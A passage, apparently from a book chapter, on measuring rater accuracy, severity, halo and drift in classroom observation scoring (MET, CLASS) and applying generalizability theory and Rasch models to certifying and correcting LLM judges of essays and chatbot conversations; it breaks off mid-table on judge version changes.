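All the checks against master scores work only if a handful of videos can show how accurate a rater is. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* tested whether they can, using MET scores on CLASS and the Framework for Teaching. The researchers averaged each rater's scores over all the dimensions of a video, subtracted the average master score and squared the difference, which makes large misses count for more. A rater who averaged 4.9 on a lesson with a master average of 4.3 would have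 an error of .6², or .36.

The researchers analysed the daily calibration tests and the unannounced validation videos separately. Raters saw the same calibration videos more than once, on average 17 days apart, so the researchers could distinguish mistakes that a rater repeated on a given video from mistakes that varied between viewings. There were fewer validation scores, but raters did not know that those scores were being checked.

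The typical error (root mean square error) was at least about as large as one standard deviation of the scores that MET lessons received. An error of that size would move a lesson of exactly average quality to the 16th or 84th percentile. Raters who had passed the certification test were therefore not reliably separating better from worse lessons within the range of teaching they normally saw.

Stable differences between raters accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance in error, so the project could not have removed most of the error by finding and retraining a few bad raters. For most rubrics and data sets, over half of the variance came from inconsistency, meaning that the same rater made different mistakes on different occasions. On some videos, raters all made the same mistake. These shared errors, which double scoring cannot detect, accounted for roughly 5 to 15 per cent of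 the variance, excluding one very odd validation video.

The small differences between raters make it hard to tell good raters from bad ones. The researchers estimated how reliably a test of n videos would do so with this formula:

reliability = R / (R + (D + I + E) / n)

R is the variance due to stable differences between raters, D to some videos being harder than others, I to particular raters having consistent trouble with particular videos, and E to everything else. If R is a generous 10 per cent of the total, the reliability is .10 for a test with one calibration video, .36 with five and .69 with 20.

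The researchers then calculated that, after five CLASS videos, the uncertainty in a rater's estimated error was about 0.4 of a scale point, or two-thirds of a standard deviation of teaching quality. With that much uncertainty, even a nearly perfect test result would not show with 95 per cent confidence that a rater's error was below one standard deviation. They concluded that it often takes more than 20 videos to show that a rater is accurate enough, which is more than a certification test can reasonably include.

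That number is probably too high. The researchers calculated the uncertainty by multiplying the spread of errors on single videos by √(1 − reliability), but the uncertainty of a five-video average should also shrink with the square root of the number of videos. Correcting this roughly halves the five-video figure, to about a third of a standard deviation. Five videos might then be enough to recognise an excellent rater, but still not enough to clear a typical one, whose error is close to the limit. The correction does not affect the large average error or the small differences between raters.

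The researchers also argue that strict screening by the MET project doesn't explain why its raters looked alike, because removing the worst raters should have made the overall error much lower than it was. They found the same pattern with two other MET rubrics and in a separate research project.

The researchers advise against using calibration results to decide who may work, but they recommend continuing the sessions. Raters keep learning when they discuss a video together, and the discussion can reveal that someone has misunderstood a dimension, as even very experienced raters sometimes do. These benefits don't require measuring anyone's accuracy precisely. The researchers warn, however, that raters who settle scores by consensus, without master scores, may all learn the same mistake.

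Teachstone's *CLASS® Coding Support* reports that 97 per cent of observers who calibrate pass recertification, compared with 80 per cent of those who do not, and that 82 per cent pass at the first attempt, compared with 51 per cent. Teachstone sells the calibration sessions, and observers who sign up may already be more conscientious, so these figures do not show how much the sessions help.

### GPT-5 and the CLASS manual

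Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *I Code or AI Code*, tried similar training on a language model. They used 87 videos, each 15 to 20 minutes long, from Hong Kong kindergarten classes of three- and four-year-olds. Eight human raters took two days of CLASS training with a certified trainer, then scored two rounds of five videos, with feedback and group discussion after each round. For the remaining videos, the researchers averaged the scores of two raters.

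GPT-5 received the CLASS manual and four rounds of practice. In each round, it received two transcripts with the human scores and notes, scored two new transcripts, and then received the human scores and notes for those as feedback. All of this was done through prompts, without changing the model's weights. GPT-5 then scored the remaining 71 transcripts. The practice and scoring together took less than ten hours.

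Across all dimensions, the weighted kappa between GPT-5 and the average human scores was .681. Fong and colleagues call this moderate agreement and note that CLASS researchers would usually accept it. The results for individual dimensions are much less encouraging.

| Dimension | Human average | GPT-5 average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Climate | 5.44 | 4.28 | .44 |
| Negative Climate (reversed) | 6.96 | 5.87 | .09 |
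| Teacher Sensitivity | 5.18 | 4.89 | .31 |
| Regard for Student Perspectives | 4.39 | 3.69 | .30 |
| Behavior Management | 5.31 | 5.45 | .16 |
| Productivity | 5.34 | 5.30 | .03 |
| Instructional Learning Formats | 4.71 | 4.65 | .14 |
| Concept Development | 2.43 | 2.83 | .13 |
| Quality of Feedback | 3.32 | 3.51 | .27 |
| Language Modeling | 3.07 | 3.32 | .14 |

On Productivity, GPT-5's average score was almost identical to the human average, but its scores gave practically no information about which classrooms the humans thought more productive. A developer who compared only averages would have counted Productivity among the model's best dimensions.

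Pooling the dimensions probably explains most of the gap between .681 and these correlations, because raters who have learned only which dimensions usually score high can still get a high pooled kappa. This is an inference from the published averages and spreads, and Fong and colleagues do not draw it. If GPT-5's scores had kept the same averages and spreads but had no relation to the human scores within any dimension, the pooled quadratic-weighted kappa would still have been about .58. Adding the correlations in the table raises it only to about .65, close to the published value. The human raters' own kappas, which ranged from .67 to .86, may be inflated in the same way.

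The comparison also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because the humans watched video and it read transcripts. A transcript does not show a smile, a tone of voice or a child wandering off, which may be why GPT-5 scored Positive Climate more than a point lower than the humans did. The missing video is a weaker explanation for its poor results on Concept Development and Language Modeling, which depend heavily on what the teacher says. On Negative Climate, the humans gave 63 of the 71 observations a perfect 7, so their scores had very little variation for the model's scores to correlate with.

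An LLM judge of text conversations would not have this handicap, because the transcript is the whole interaction. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge could score a chatbot. It also cannot show whether the manual and the practice helped, because Fong and colleagues did not compare the trained model with an untrained one. But GPT-5 went through much the same steps as the human raters, and its pooled kappa was within their range. A developer who certified it on that basis would have missed that it could barely rank classrooms on most dimensions.

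### What certifying an LLM judge would take

A human trainee spends well over an hour watching the five videos of a CLASS test. An LLM judge can score hundreds of conversations in that time, so a developer can measure the judge's accuracy far more precisely. If a judge would come within one point of the master score 80 per cent of the time in the long run, its result on a test of 50 conversations could easily be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent, while its result on a test of 1,000 would nearly always be between 77 and 83 per cent.

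The conversations in a test would have to differ from one another, since a judge that scores the same conversation again tends to repeat its mistakes. The test should therefore include many kinds of users and problems, with plenty of examples at every score level so that a judge cannot pass by always giving the most common score. It should also have a separate pass mark for each dimension.

Running such a test costs very little, but experts have to supply the master scores. The MET experts scored about 50 videos per rubric, with up to six people discussing each one. Scoring a thousand conversations this way would take a great deal of expert time, even though reading a conversation is quicker than watching a lesson.

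Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software, built at the American research institute RAND, for getting more test items from a small set of cases. It uses a language model to rewrite existing responses. Some rewrites should leave the score unchanged, such as a paraphrase, a longer version or a copy with different spacing. Others should change it, for example by turning an acceptable answer into one that breaks the rubric. The software can also generate responses for each level of a scale. A person can then accept, edit or reject each item before it goes to the judge.

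Dev and colleagues tried the software on several judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and found none that was reliable on every kind of task. When the software rewrote responses to reverse the correct yes-or-no verdict, the judges gave the expected verdict 63 per cent of the time on one set of safety questions and 50 per cent on another. Running all the tests on a judge for one of these sets cost between about 11 cents and two dollars, according to the published figures. Most of the tests had only ten items, so one or two odd items could change a result considerably, and stronger models are now available.

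The judges did worst on school essays, which they scored from 1 to 6. They matched the expected score exactly in only 37 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. Exact agreement is a strict standard on a six-point scale, and on essays that a model had written to fit each score level, the judges missed by less than half a point on average. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges' scoring more than changes in wording do, but the essay results are weak evidence for this. The average match was only 37.5 per cent on unaltered copies, compared with 35 to 52.5 per cent after layout changes, so the judges would probably have missed many of those scores even without the changes.

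Human review mattered most for long interactions. The reviewers accepted the rewritten essays and single responses without edits. But when the software inserted violations into records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, the reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records. A conversation in which a chatbot gradually loses track of what the user needs is closer to those records than to a single response, so developers should expect to do a lot of editing.

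A developer would also need to keep some test items hidden, though for a slightly different reason than in the MET project. Validation videos work because the rater does not know which videos they are. With an LLM judge, it matters most that the person writing the prompt cannot see the items or their master scores. Someone who can see the scores will tend to revise the prompt until the judge reproduces them, and the judge may then do well on those conversations and badly on others. Published items can also end up in the training data of later models. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the development team to hold the items, mix them in with ordinary conversations and report only the results.

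Finding someone entitled to set the master scores is the hardest requirement. The developers of CLASS can define a 5 on Teacher Sensitivity because they defined the dimension. In the trial of the RAND software, GPT-4o mini wrote the variations and Gemini 3 Pro checked most of the expected scores. That may be enough to test whether a judge ignores extra spaces, but a judge that passes a test of tact built this way has only matched another model's scores for tact. The company that built the chatbot could appoint its own experts, but it has an interest in high scores.

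Independent experts would not always agree either. A nurse might give the chatbot a 2 for its reply to the woman whose father is in hospital, because it ignored the danger of driving while shaking, and a grief counsellor might give it a 4 because it was gentle with someone in shock. They could follow the MET procedure, reread the conversation together and settle on a 3. But they disagree about what the woman needed, and a judge trained to answer 3 would reflect neither expert's view. It would be better to keep such conversations in the test and publish both experts' scores and reasons beside the agreed score. If the test writers left them out, as they do with borderline videos, nobody would know how the judge handles them.

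## Severity, halo and the sources of variation in scores

A certification test counts how often a rater misses the master score, but not whether the rater scored too high or too low. Suppose five conversations have master scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge passes a test that accepts scores within one point, and its scores correlate perfectly with the master scores. But if the developer wants conversations to reach a 5, two do so by the master scores and only one by the judge's. Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters, or than the reference, across cases, and this judge is severe by one point. A rater who tends to score higher is lenient.

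Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression affects scores on dimensions that should be judged separately. When a chatbot replies to a woman whose father is in hospital, a judge may be right to give it a 6 for warmth. If the judge also gives it a 6 for responsiveness and a 6 for attention to safety, the warm wording has probably raised those two scores. Halo is difficult to prove from scores alone, because a chatbot that does one thing well often does others well too, so its scores would correlate across dimensions even if the judge considered each one separately. Only the correlation beyond what real quality would produce counts as halo, and nobody can observe real quality directly.

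*Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments* (Wind, 2018) found that raters' severity and their tendency to keep to the middle of the scale substantially changed estimates of students' achievement and decisions about how to classify them.

### Dividing up the variance

Agreement statistics combine all the reasons scores differ into one number. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates these reasons. Suppose three judges score the same three conversations.

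| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Conversation 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Conversation 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Judge B always scores one point below judge A, which is a difference in severity. Judge C has the same average as judge A but scores conversation 3 above conversation 2. Judge C may consistently give credit for something in conversation 3, which would be an interaction between the judge and the case, or its scores may just vary from run to run. Running judge C again would show which explanation is right, but with only one score per judge and conversation, the two can't be told apart, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains.

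A generalizability study estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of a single score:

variance = B + S + I + E

As in the intraclass correlation, B is the variance due to differences between cases and S the variance due to severity. The intraclass correlation usually counts interactions between raters and cases as part of E, but here they have their own term, I, and E covers only what is left, such as variation between runs. A decision study then uses the four estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. With n judges and m runs of each,

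dependability = B / (B + S/n + I/n + E/(n × m))

Dependability applies when someone uses the scores as they stand, for example to decide whether a conversation reached a 5. If the same judges score every case and the developer only wants to rank the cases, S drops out of the formula, because a severe judge lowers all the scores equally. Extra runs reduce only E, while extra judges reduce S, I and E.

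Hill and colleagues ran both kinds of study on a rubric for mathematics lessons. Nine raters scored three lessons from each of eight middle-school teachers. The results for four of the rubric's items show why agreement alone is a poor guide.

| Item | Agreement between raters | Share of variance due to teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 85% | 13% |
| Developing generalizations | 83% | 0% |
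| Representations | 69% | 1% |
| Mathematical language | 55% | 42% |

Raters agreed least about mathematical language, yet that item distinguished teachers far better than the other three. They agreed closely about major errors and generalizations, probably because both were rare, as open hostility is in CLASS observations. Hill and colleagues dropped the item on representations and rewrote the one on generalizations. On another item, mathematical explanations, differences in rater severity accounted for 21 per cent of the variance. Interviews showed that the raters understood the item differently, so the researchers changed the training.

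Severity mattered most for the dimension that covered students' participation. With two raters and three lessons per teacher, reliability was .81 for ranking teachers but only .60 for comparing them with a fixed standard. Hill and colleagues estimated that raising the .60 to .81 would take at least three more raters per lesson and three more lessons per teacher. The study was meant as an illustration, and its eight teachers are too few for precise figures. Still, it shows that a school district's scores could be reliable enough to identify its weakest teachers but not to decide who meets a standard for tenure.

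Like agreement statistics, a generalizability study cannot detect an error that all the raters make. It counts the effect of such an error as a real difference between cases. *What is in a Score* (White, 2025) compared classroom raters' scores with master scores as well as with each other, and found that rater error was largely systematic and that analyses of agreement may miss some of it.

### Estimating each rater's severity

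A generalizability study estimates how much raters differ in severity. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that John Linacre published in 1989, estimates the severity of each rater and the quality of each case together. In its usual form,

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k. The quality of the case is θ, and δ is how hard it is to score well on the dimension. The rater's severity is ρ, and τ(k) is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to a score of k. These four parameters are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose one judge is equally likely to give a conversation a 4 or a 5. For a judge one logit more severe, the odds of a 5 against a 4 fall from 1 to e⁻¹, or about .37. When the more severe judge gives one of those two scores, it gives a 5 about 27 per cent of the time, compared with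 50 per cent for the first judge.

A computer program searches for the values that make the observed scores most probable. Raters need not all score every case, but their cases must overlap. Suppose one judge scores only chatbot X and averages 5, and another scores only chatbot Y and averages 4. Either chatbot Y is worse or its judge is harsher, and no statistical method can determine which. Hill and colleagues pointed out the same problem with school principals. They usually observe only their own teachers, so equal scores from two schools need not mean equal teaching. Readers face this problem when two AI companies publish scores from different judges, unless both judges have also scored some of the same conversations.

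Studies of classroom observers have found clear differences in severity. In *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching*, the severities of eight supervisors who scored apprentices ranged from −1.57 to 0.80 logits. For the same performance, the most lenient supervisor's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were therefore about 11 times those of the most severe. The most lenient supervisor was unusual, though, and among the other seven the odds differed by a factor of about four at most.

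*Examining Rater Effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System* (2021) found significant rater effects in all three CLASS domains when 13 observers scored 77 teachers. Adjusting for these effects did not strengthen the relationship between CLASS scores and children's outcomes, although the researchers had suspected that differences in severity might explain why it is so weak. Severity can make scores unfair to individual teachers without being the main reason the scores predict outcomes poorly.

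The Rasch model measures a rater's severity only relative to the other raters, so master scores are needed to show whether all of them are too harsh. The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally severe on good and bad cases. It further assumes that scores on different dimensions are independent once quality, difficulty and severity are known, an assumption that halo violates.

### Correcting human labels

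AI developers often compare LLM judges' scores with human scores, and human raters vary in severity too. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to scores OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on four dimensions from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

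T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback scored higher than T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish concluded that the raw scores had misrepresented how the systems compared, because some systems had harsher raters than others.

There are reasons to doubt so large a change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's scores about equally, and correcting for severity should not have changed the ranking much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately for each system, because they could not estimate a version covering all the systems at once. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, which may have contributed to the new order. The two researchers describe the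 work as a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way of finding raters who need attention, such as rater 10, than as a new ranking of the systems.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested language models for rater habits such as severity and halo. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analyses before collecting any data, and the project cost about $460 in model fees.

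The audit shows what can go wrong when language models act as raters, but its figures may not apply to judges of chatbots. The models scored student essays, which are finished texts, whereas the quality of a chatbot's reply depends on what the user needed and did next. The models also had to give scores without writing out any reasoning first.

ENEM essays get 0 to 200 points for each of five competencies, or up to 1,000 in total. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points. The judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56 and did not reflect these differences in severity. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, but Sonnet's average score was 149 points lower.

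The human ENEM scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and little is known about the markers, so the zero point is uncertain. This does not affect the differences between judges. The English essays each had two trained raters, whose average severity differed by 1 per cent of the scale or less, while the judges' severities spread over 15 to 33 per cent of the scale. Eleven judges will tend to spread further than two people, but the judges still varied about 8 to 15 times as much on a measure that allows for this.

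A severe judge can fail many essays that human raters would pass. At a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the ENEM essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. On one set of English essays, the corresponding figure ranged from 11 to 86 per cent across judges, compared with 4 per cent for a trained human rater.

Severity also depended on the rubric's wording. When Sunkavalli rephrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept almost the same order from lenient to severe, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of .89. After a similar change to the English rubric, the correlation was only .56. A severity estimate therefore applies to a specific combination of judge and prompt.

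Language models are not always harsher than people. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper that applied the Rasch model to scores for school writing, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity. In the audit, correcting for severity did not clearly change which judge agreed best with the humans. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but none of the swaps was larger than chance could have produced. Severity matters most when a developer reports a chatbot's score on its own, such as an average of 5.2 or a pass rate of 90 per cent. If one judge scores two chatbots, a constant severity cancels out of the comparison.

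### When severity depends on the case

Severity often varies. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include many that the human markers overrated. To check, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and measured the judges' errors against the other's. The judges were clearly harsher on better essays in two of the four sets. One set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse.

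*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that severity can also depend on the question. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered ten questions about social media comments, on matters from disrespect to incitement to genocide, and their answers were compared with those of thousands of people. A severe rater here gives lower scores for hatefulness, and so lets more comments pass. All nine models were less severe than the median person. They were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but usually less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising or calling for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol concluded from the largest disagreements that the models interpreted the gravest questions more literally than people did.

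The models' severity also varied with the group that a comment attacked. All nine were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and they were generally less likely to rate comments about gay people that way. A judge of conversations could similarly be harsher on replies to some kinds of user than to others, and averaging its severity across all users would hide the difference. Putting the most serious questions first also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give higher scores.

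The models agreed closely on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .76, which many researchers would accept. But the Rasch model also showed that they weren't using the five possible answers as five ordered steps. At least one of the middle answers was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Merging neighbouring answers would be a reasonable remedy, and this had already been done for several questions when the original human data set was built.

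In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested small changes to the judge's prompt. They used a model related to the Rasch model in which prompts can also differ in how sharply they separate good cases from bad. Seven judges scored summaries, chatbot answers, images and, most relevantly here, short dialogues. Each judge used an original prompt and three variants, which had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. No judge met their consistency standards on every criterion.

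Choi and colleagues report that more detailed instructions made the dialogue scores more consistent and that asking the judge to reason first helped further, but this was true of only some judges. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, its inconsistency fell from .28 to .10 with detailed instructions, and to .01 when it was also asked to reason first. For GPT-4o mini, adding the request for reasoning increased inconsistency on all five dialogue criteria.

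Their measure of prompt consistency also does not detect severity. It depends on how tightly cases of similar estimated quality cluster at each score. If a typing error in the prompt made a judge lower every score by one point, the same cases would stay together and the measure would still show perfect consistency. They calculate their reliability coefficient from one judge's scores under four nearly identical prompts, so it counts the judge's stable habits as quality. On the image tasks, the coefficient ranged from .80 to .96, although the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's.

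### The disputed result on halo

Sunkavalli measured halo in the essay scores by fitting a Rasch model and correlating the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, across the five competencies. If a judge's residuals all rise and fall together, the judge may be scoring every competency from the same general impression of the essay.

On the ENEM essays, the correlation averaged .26 for the language models and ranged from .15 to .49 across individual judges. It averaged .15 for human raters of two sets of English essays. The difference was just over the .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance as evidence of greater halo in the models. But the human raters scored English essays with a different rubric from the one the models used on the Portuguese essays.

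Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits of the same English essays as the human raters, and the result reversed. The judges' median halo was .19 on one set, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on the other, compared with .53 and .59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set.

The human figures also changed, although the human scores were the same. The figures were between .00 and .26 in the original analysis and rose to between .36 and .59 when Sunkavalli fitted the Rasch model to humans and language models together. A statistic that depends so heavily on which other raters are included cannot settle the question. Sunkavalli considers the question open and acknowledges that the second check might never have happened if the first result had been the opposite.

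The audit's test of a remedy for halo is more useful to developers. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again, with a separate call to the model for each competency instead of one call for all five. The median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved, but the method needed five times as many calls. Some of the drop may come from random variation, since separate calls vary independently, which also weakens correlations. A developer who tries this should therefore check that the separate scores are closer to the master scores as well as less alike.

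### How many judges, and how many runs

The audit's variances for total ENEM scores are enough to work out a decision study. "Prompt" here means the essay topic, not the instructions to the judge.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and prompt | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judge (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Replication (runs) | 1,877 | 7.8% |

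For one judge and one run, the error variance is 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 = 9,641, so dependability is 14,552 / (14,552 + 9,641) = .60. Ten runs of the same judge reduce only the replication variance, from 1,877 to 188, which raises dependability to .65. Even an unlimited number of runs would add less than .01 to that. Five judges with one run each divide the entire error variance by five, which raises dependability to .88 with half as many calls.

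| Design | Dependability | Reliability for ranking essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | .60 | .72 | 98 points |
| One judge, ten runs | .65 | .79 | 89 points |
| Two judges, one run each | .75 | .84 | 69 points |
| Five judges, one run each | .88 | .93 | 44 points |

The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, as if the judges were a random sample from a large and varied population. That assumption is doubtful for judges with a common training lineage. If their errors are alike, the dependability of five judges will be below .88.

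Sunkavalli's own dependability figures look much better. Nine of the twelve judges reached .80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But those figures measure only whether the same judge would give the same score again, while the .60 also accounts for the chance that a different judge might have given a different score.

A panel's score can be dependable without being accurate. Dependability describes how well the score would match the average of all judges of this kind, and that average may be wrong. According to their published severities, the twelve judges score 88 points below humans on average. A larger panel of similar judges would give more dependable scores, but they would still be 88 points too low by the human standard.

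Conversations with a single modern chatbot may well differ less in quality than student essays, which would change the figures. If the variance between cases were half as large and the errors stayed the same, dependability would be .43 with one judge and .79 with five. The audit's table also leaves out the wording of the rubric, which affected severity on the English essays. A developer could include it by giving each judge several versions of the prompt.

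Developers also tend to care more about a chatbot's average over hundreds of conversations than about any single one. Most other errors average out over a large sample, but a judge's severity remains because it is the same in every conversation. With the audit's variances, one judge's average over 500 essays would still have a typical error of about 64 points, and scoring thousands more would hardly reduce it. Using five independent judges would reduce it to about 28.

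### Correcting a judge with anchors

Human-scored cases can correct a severe judge more directly than a panel can. In the simplest adjustment, experts give master scores to an anchor set, the judge scores the same cases, and the developer adds the average difference to all the judge's later scores. If the experts average 5.0 on 30 conversations and the judge averages 4.2, the developer adds 0.8.

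Sunkavalli tried this on the ENEM essays, using anchors to correct each judge's scores and then testing the correction on other essays. The typical error (root mean square error), averaged over the judges, was 191 points without correction, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so the first 10 anchors accounted for more than three-quarters of the improvement.

Adding anchors soon stops helping because most of the remaining error differs from essay to essay, and correcting for the judge's average error can't remove it. If the judge's errors vary around their average with a standard deviation of s, an average estimated from n anchors has a standard error of s/√n, and the total error after correction is s√(1 + 1/n). With s at about 160, this gives roughly 168, 163 and 161 for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, very close to the audit's results. More anchors could never bring the error below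 about 160.

Corrections more elaborate than a plain shift helped little. Rescaling the judge's scores as well as shifting them gave an error of 154 with 100 anchors, an improvement small enough to be chance. Matching the judge's whole distribution of scores to the human one gave an error of 178, worse than a plain shift, because 100 anchors were too few to estimate it well.

At the pass mark of 600, a plain shift based on 100 anchors cut the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56 to 10 per cent. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1 to 16 per cent, so more than a quarter were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the judges was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help, even after correction.

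Some of those apparent mistakes may be errors in the human scores. Hardy's *All that Glitters* compared human and GPT ratings of classroom teaching and found that, when the human labels are poor, standard statistics can hide both how poor they are and how good the model is. The English essays allow a fairer comparison because a second trained rater also scored them. There, the best judge came closer to one rater's scores than the other rater did in only one of the four sets.

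A correction may also fail on a different kind of text. The judges' severity differed between the Portuguese and English essays, with shifts ranging from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted severity by nearly as much on the same essays. A developer who corrects a judge with anchors from casual chats should not expect the correction to hold for people in distress. Those conversations would need separate anchors, scored with the same rubric and prompt.

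## Drift in human raters and version changes in judges

A developer who corrects a judge with anchors assumes that it will score the same way next month. But human raters often change how they score over time, and providers replace the models behind LLM judges. When average scores rise from one period to the next, the cause may be a better teacher or chatbot, or a change in how the rater or judge scores.

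| What changed | In a classroom study | With an LLM judge | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing rated | The teaching improves | The chatbot or its users change | The same raters score old and new cases in mixed order |
| One rater | An observer becomes harsher | Unlikely while the weights, prompt and settings stay fixed | The rater rescores old cases |
| A group's reading of the rubric | Observers all start to count a quick nod as a response to a child | The experts who set master scores come to read the rubric differently | People outside the group rescore old cases |
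| The instrument | The developers publish a new edition of CLASS | The provider replaces the model | Both versions score the same cases |

Drift is a change over time in how one rater applies the same rubric. Version shift is a change in scores caused by replacing one version of a judge model with another.

### Separating the raters' trend from the teachers'

When an observer scores lessons live, a drop in scores between October and March could mean that either the teaching or the observer changed, and the scores alone cannot show which. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, separated the two because they knew both when each lesson took place and when a rater scored it. They used two years of scores from 458 middle-school teachers, collected with the secondary-school version of CLASS.

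Suppose a rater scores many October lessons in her first week and many other October lessons six months later. If the later scores are lower on average, the rater has probably changed, because the lessons come from the same time of year. If she scores October and March lessons on the same day, a consistent difference between them suggests that the teaching changed.

Casabianca and colleagues extended a generalizability study to make these comparisons across all the lessons at once. In simplified form, their model is

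score = T + L + f(lesson date) + R + g(scoring date) + h(rater, scoring date) + E

T is the teacher's usual quality, L is whatever was particular to the lesson, and R is the effect of the rater's usual severity. The curve f follows the average quality of teaching through the study, g follows the average severity of all the raters, and h follows each rater's departures from that average. E is everything else. Because f, g and h are flexible curves, the model can capture a steep change in the first week followed by a slow one.

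The raters changed much more than the teaching, which declined slightly. They gave relatively high scores at first, became harsher very quickly in their first days of scoring, and continued to drift through nearly two years of work. Casabianca and colleagues found that the raters did not converge on a common level of severity, despite using the same rubric for that long, and estimated that the differences between raters grew.

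Briggs and Alzen (2018), in *Making Inferences about Teacher Observation Scores over Time*, estimated that the trend in raters had two to three times the effect of the trend in teachers. Both trends accounted for only a small share of the variance in scores, but even a small trend can ruin a comparison. If the raters in a trial of a coaching programme score all the autumn lessons in their first week and all the spring lessons later, the coaching will seem to have made the teachers worse. Giving raters the lessons in random order prevents most of this problem. Certification alone is not enough, because raters take the test just before they drift fastest, and yearly recertification comes long afterwards.

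New raters may be too generous, so some of the early fall may bring their scores closer to the rubric. Only a comparison with master scores could show whether the harsher scores are more accurate.

### Mood and the time of the observation

Raters' scores also vary from day to day. *Emotional Bias in Classroom Observations* (2017) describes two studies with separate sets of raters and about 5,000 videotaped interactions from fifth- and sixth-grade classrooms. Raters tended to give higher CLASS scores when they were in a more positive mood than usual, despite professional training, certification tests and regular calibration meetings. The result is an association, so something else, such as a good night's sleep, could explain both the mood and the scores.

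Unlike drift, mood has no lasting direction. Raters' good and bad moods partly cancel out when several of them score a teacher on different days, but not when everyone scores one group of teachers on the last afternoon before a holiday.

Teachers also have good and bad days. Briggs and Alzen call the occasion of an observation a "hidden" facet because most studies do not separate it from the lesson. Suppose lasting differences between teachers have a variance of .40, day-to-day variation adds .10 and all other errors add .50. The reliability of a single score is then .40. But if all of a teacher's lessons come from one day, a generalizability study cannot separate that day's variation from the teacher's usual quality, and it will estimate the reliability as .50.

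Briggs and Alzen suspect that this problem inflates published reliability estimates, such as the MET project's .59 for two lessons scored by two raters. The risk is greatest when the observations are close together in time. When the lessons are on different days, most of the daily variation appears as differences between lessons, which the analysis correctly counts as error.

Measuring improvement is harder than measuring quality at one point in time, because errors in both the earlier and later scores affect the result. Using MET scores on the Framework for Teaching, Briggs and Alzen found that distinguishing teachers' rates of improvement with a reliability of .38 took at least eight observations over two years. They knew when the lessons took place but not when they were scored, so they could not correct for any rater drift.

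A chatbot's developer can likewise misread scores from a single period. During one week of exam season, many users may be anxious students, and a low average score for that week may reflect their needs more than any lasting quality of the chatbot.

### When a provider replaces the judge

Fatigue and mood do not affect the scores of an LLM judge with fixed weights. If each conversation goes to the model in a separate call, the model scores the thousandth the same way as the first, apart from random variation between runs, until the provider changes the model.

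The essay audit by Sunkavalli included five pairs of older and newer judges. Each pair scored the same Portuguese essays, out of 1,000 points.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
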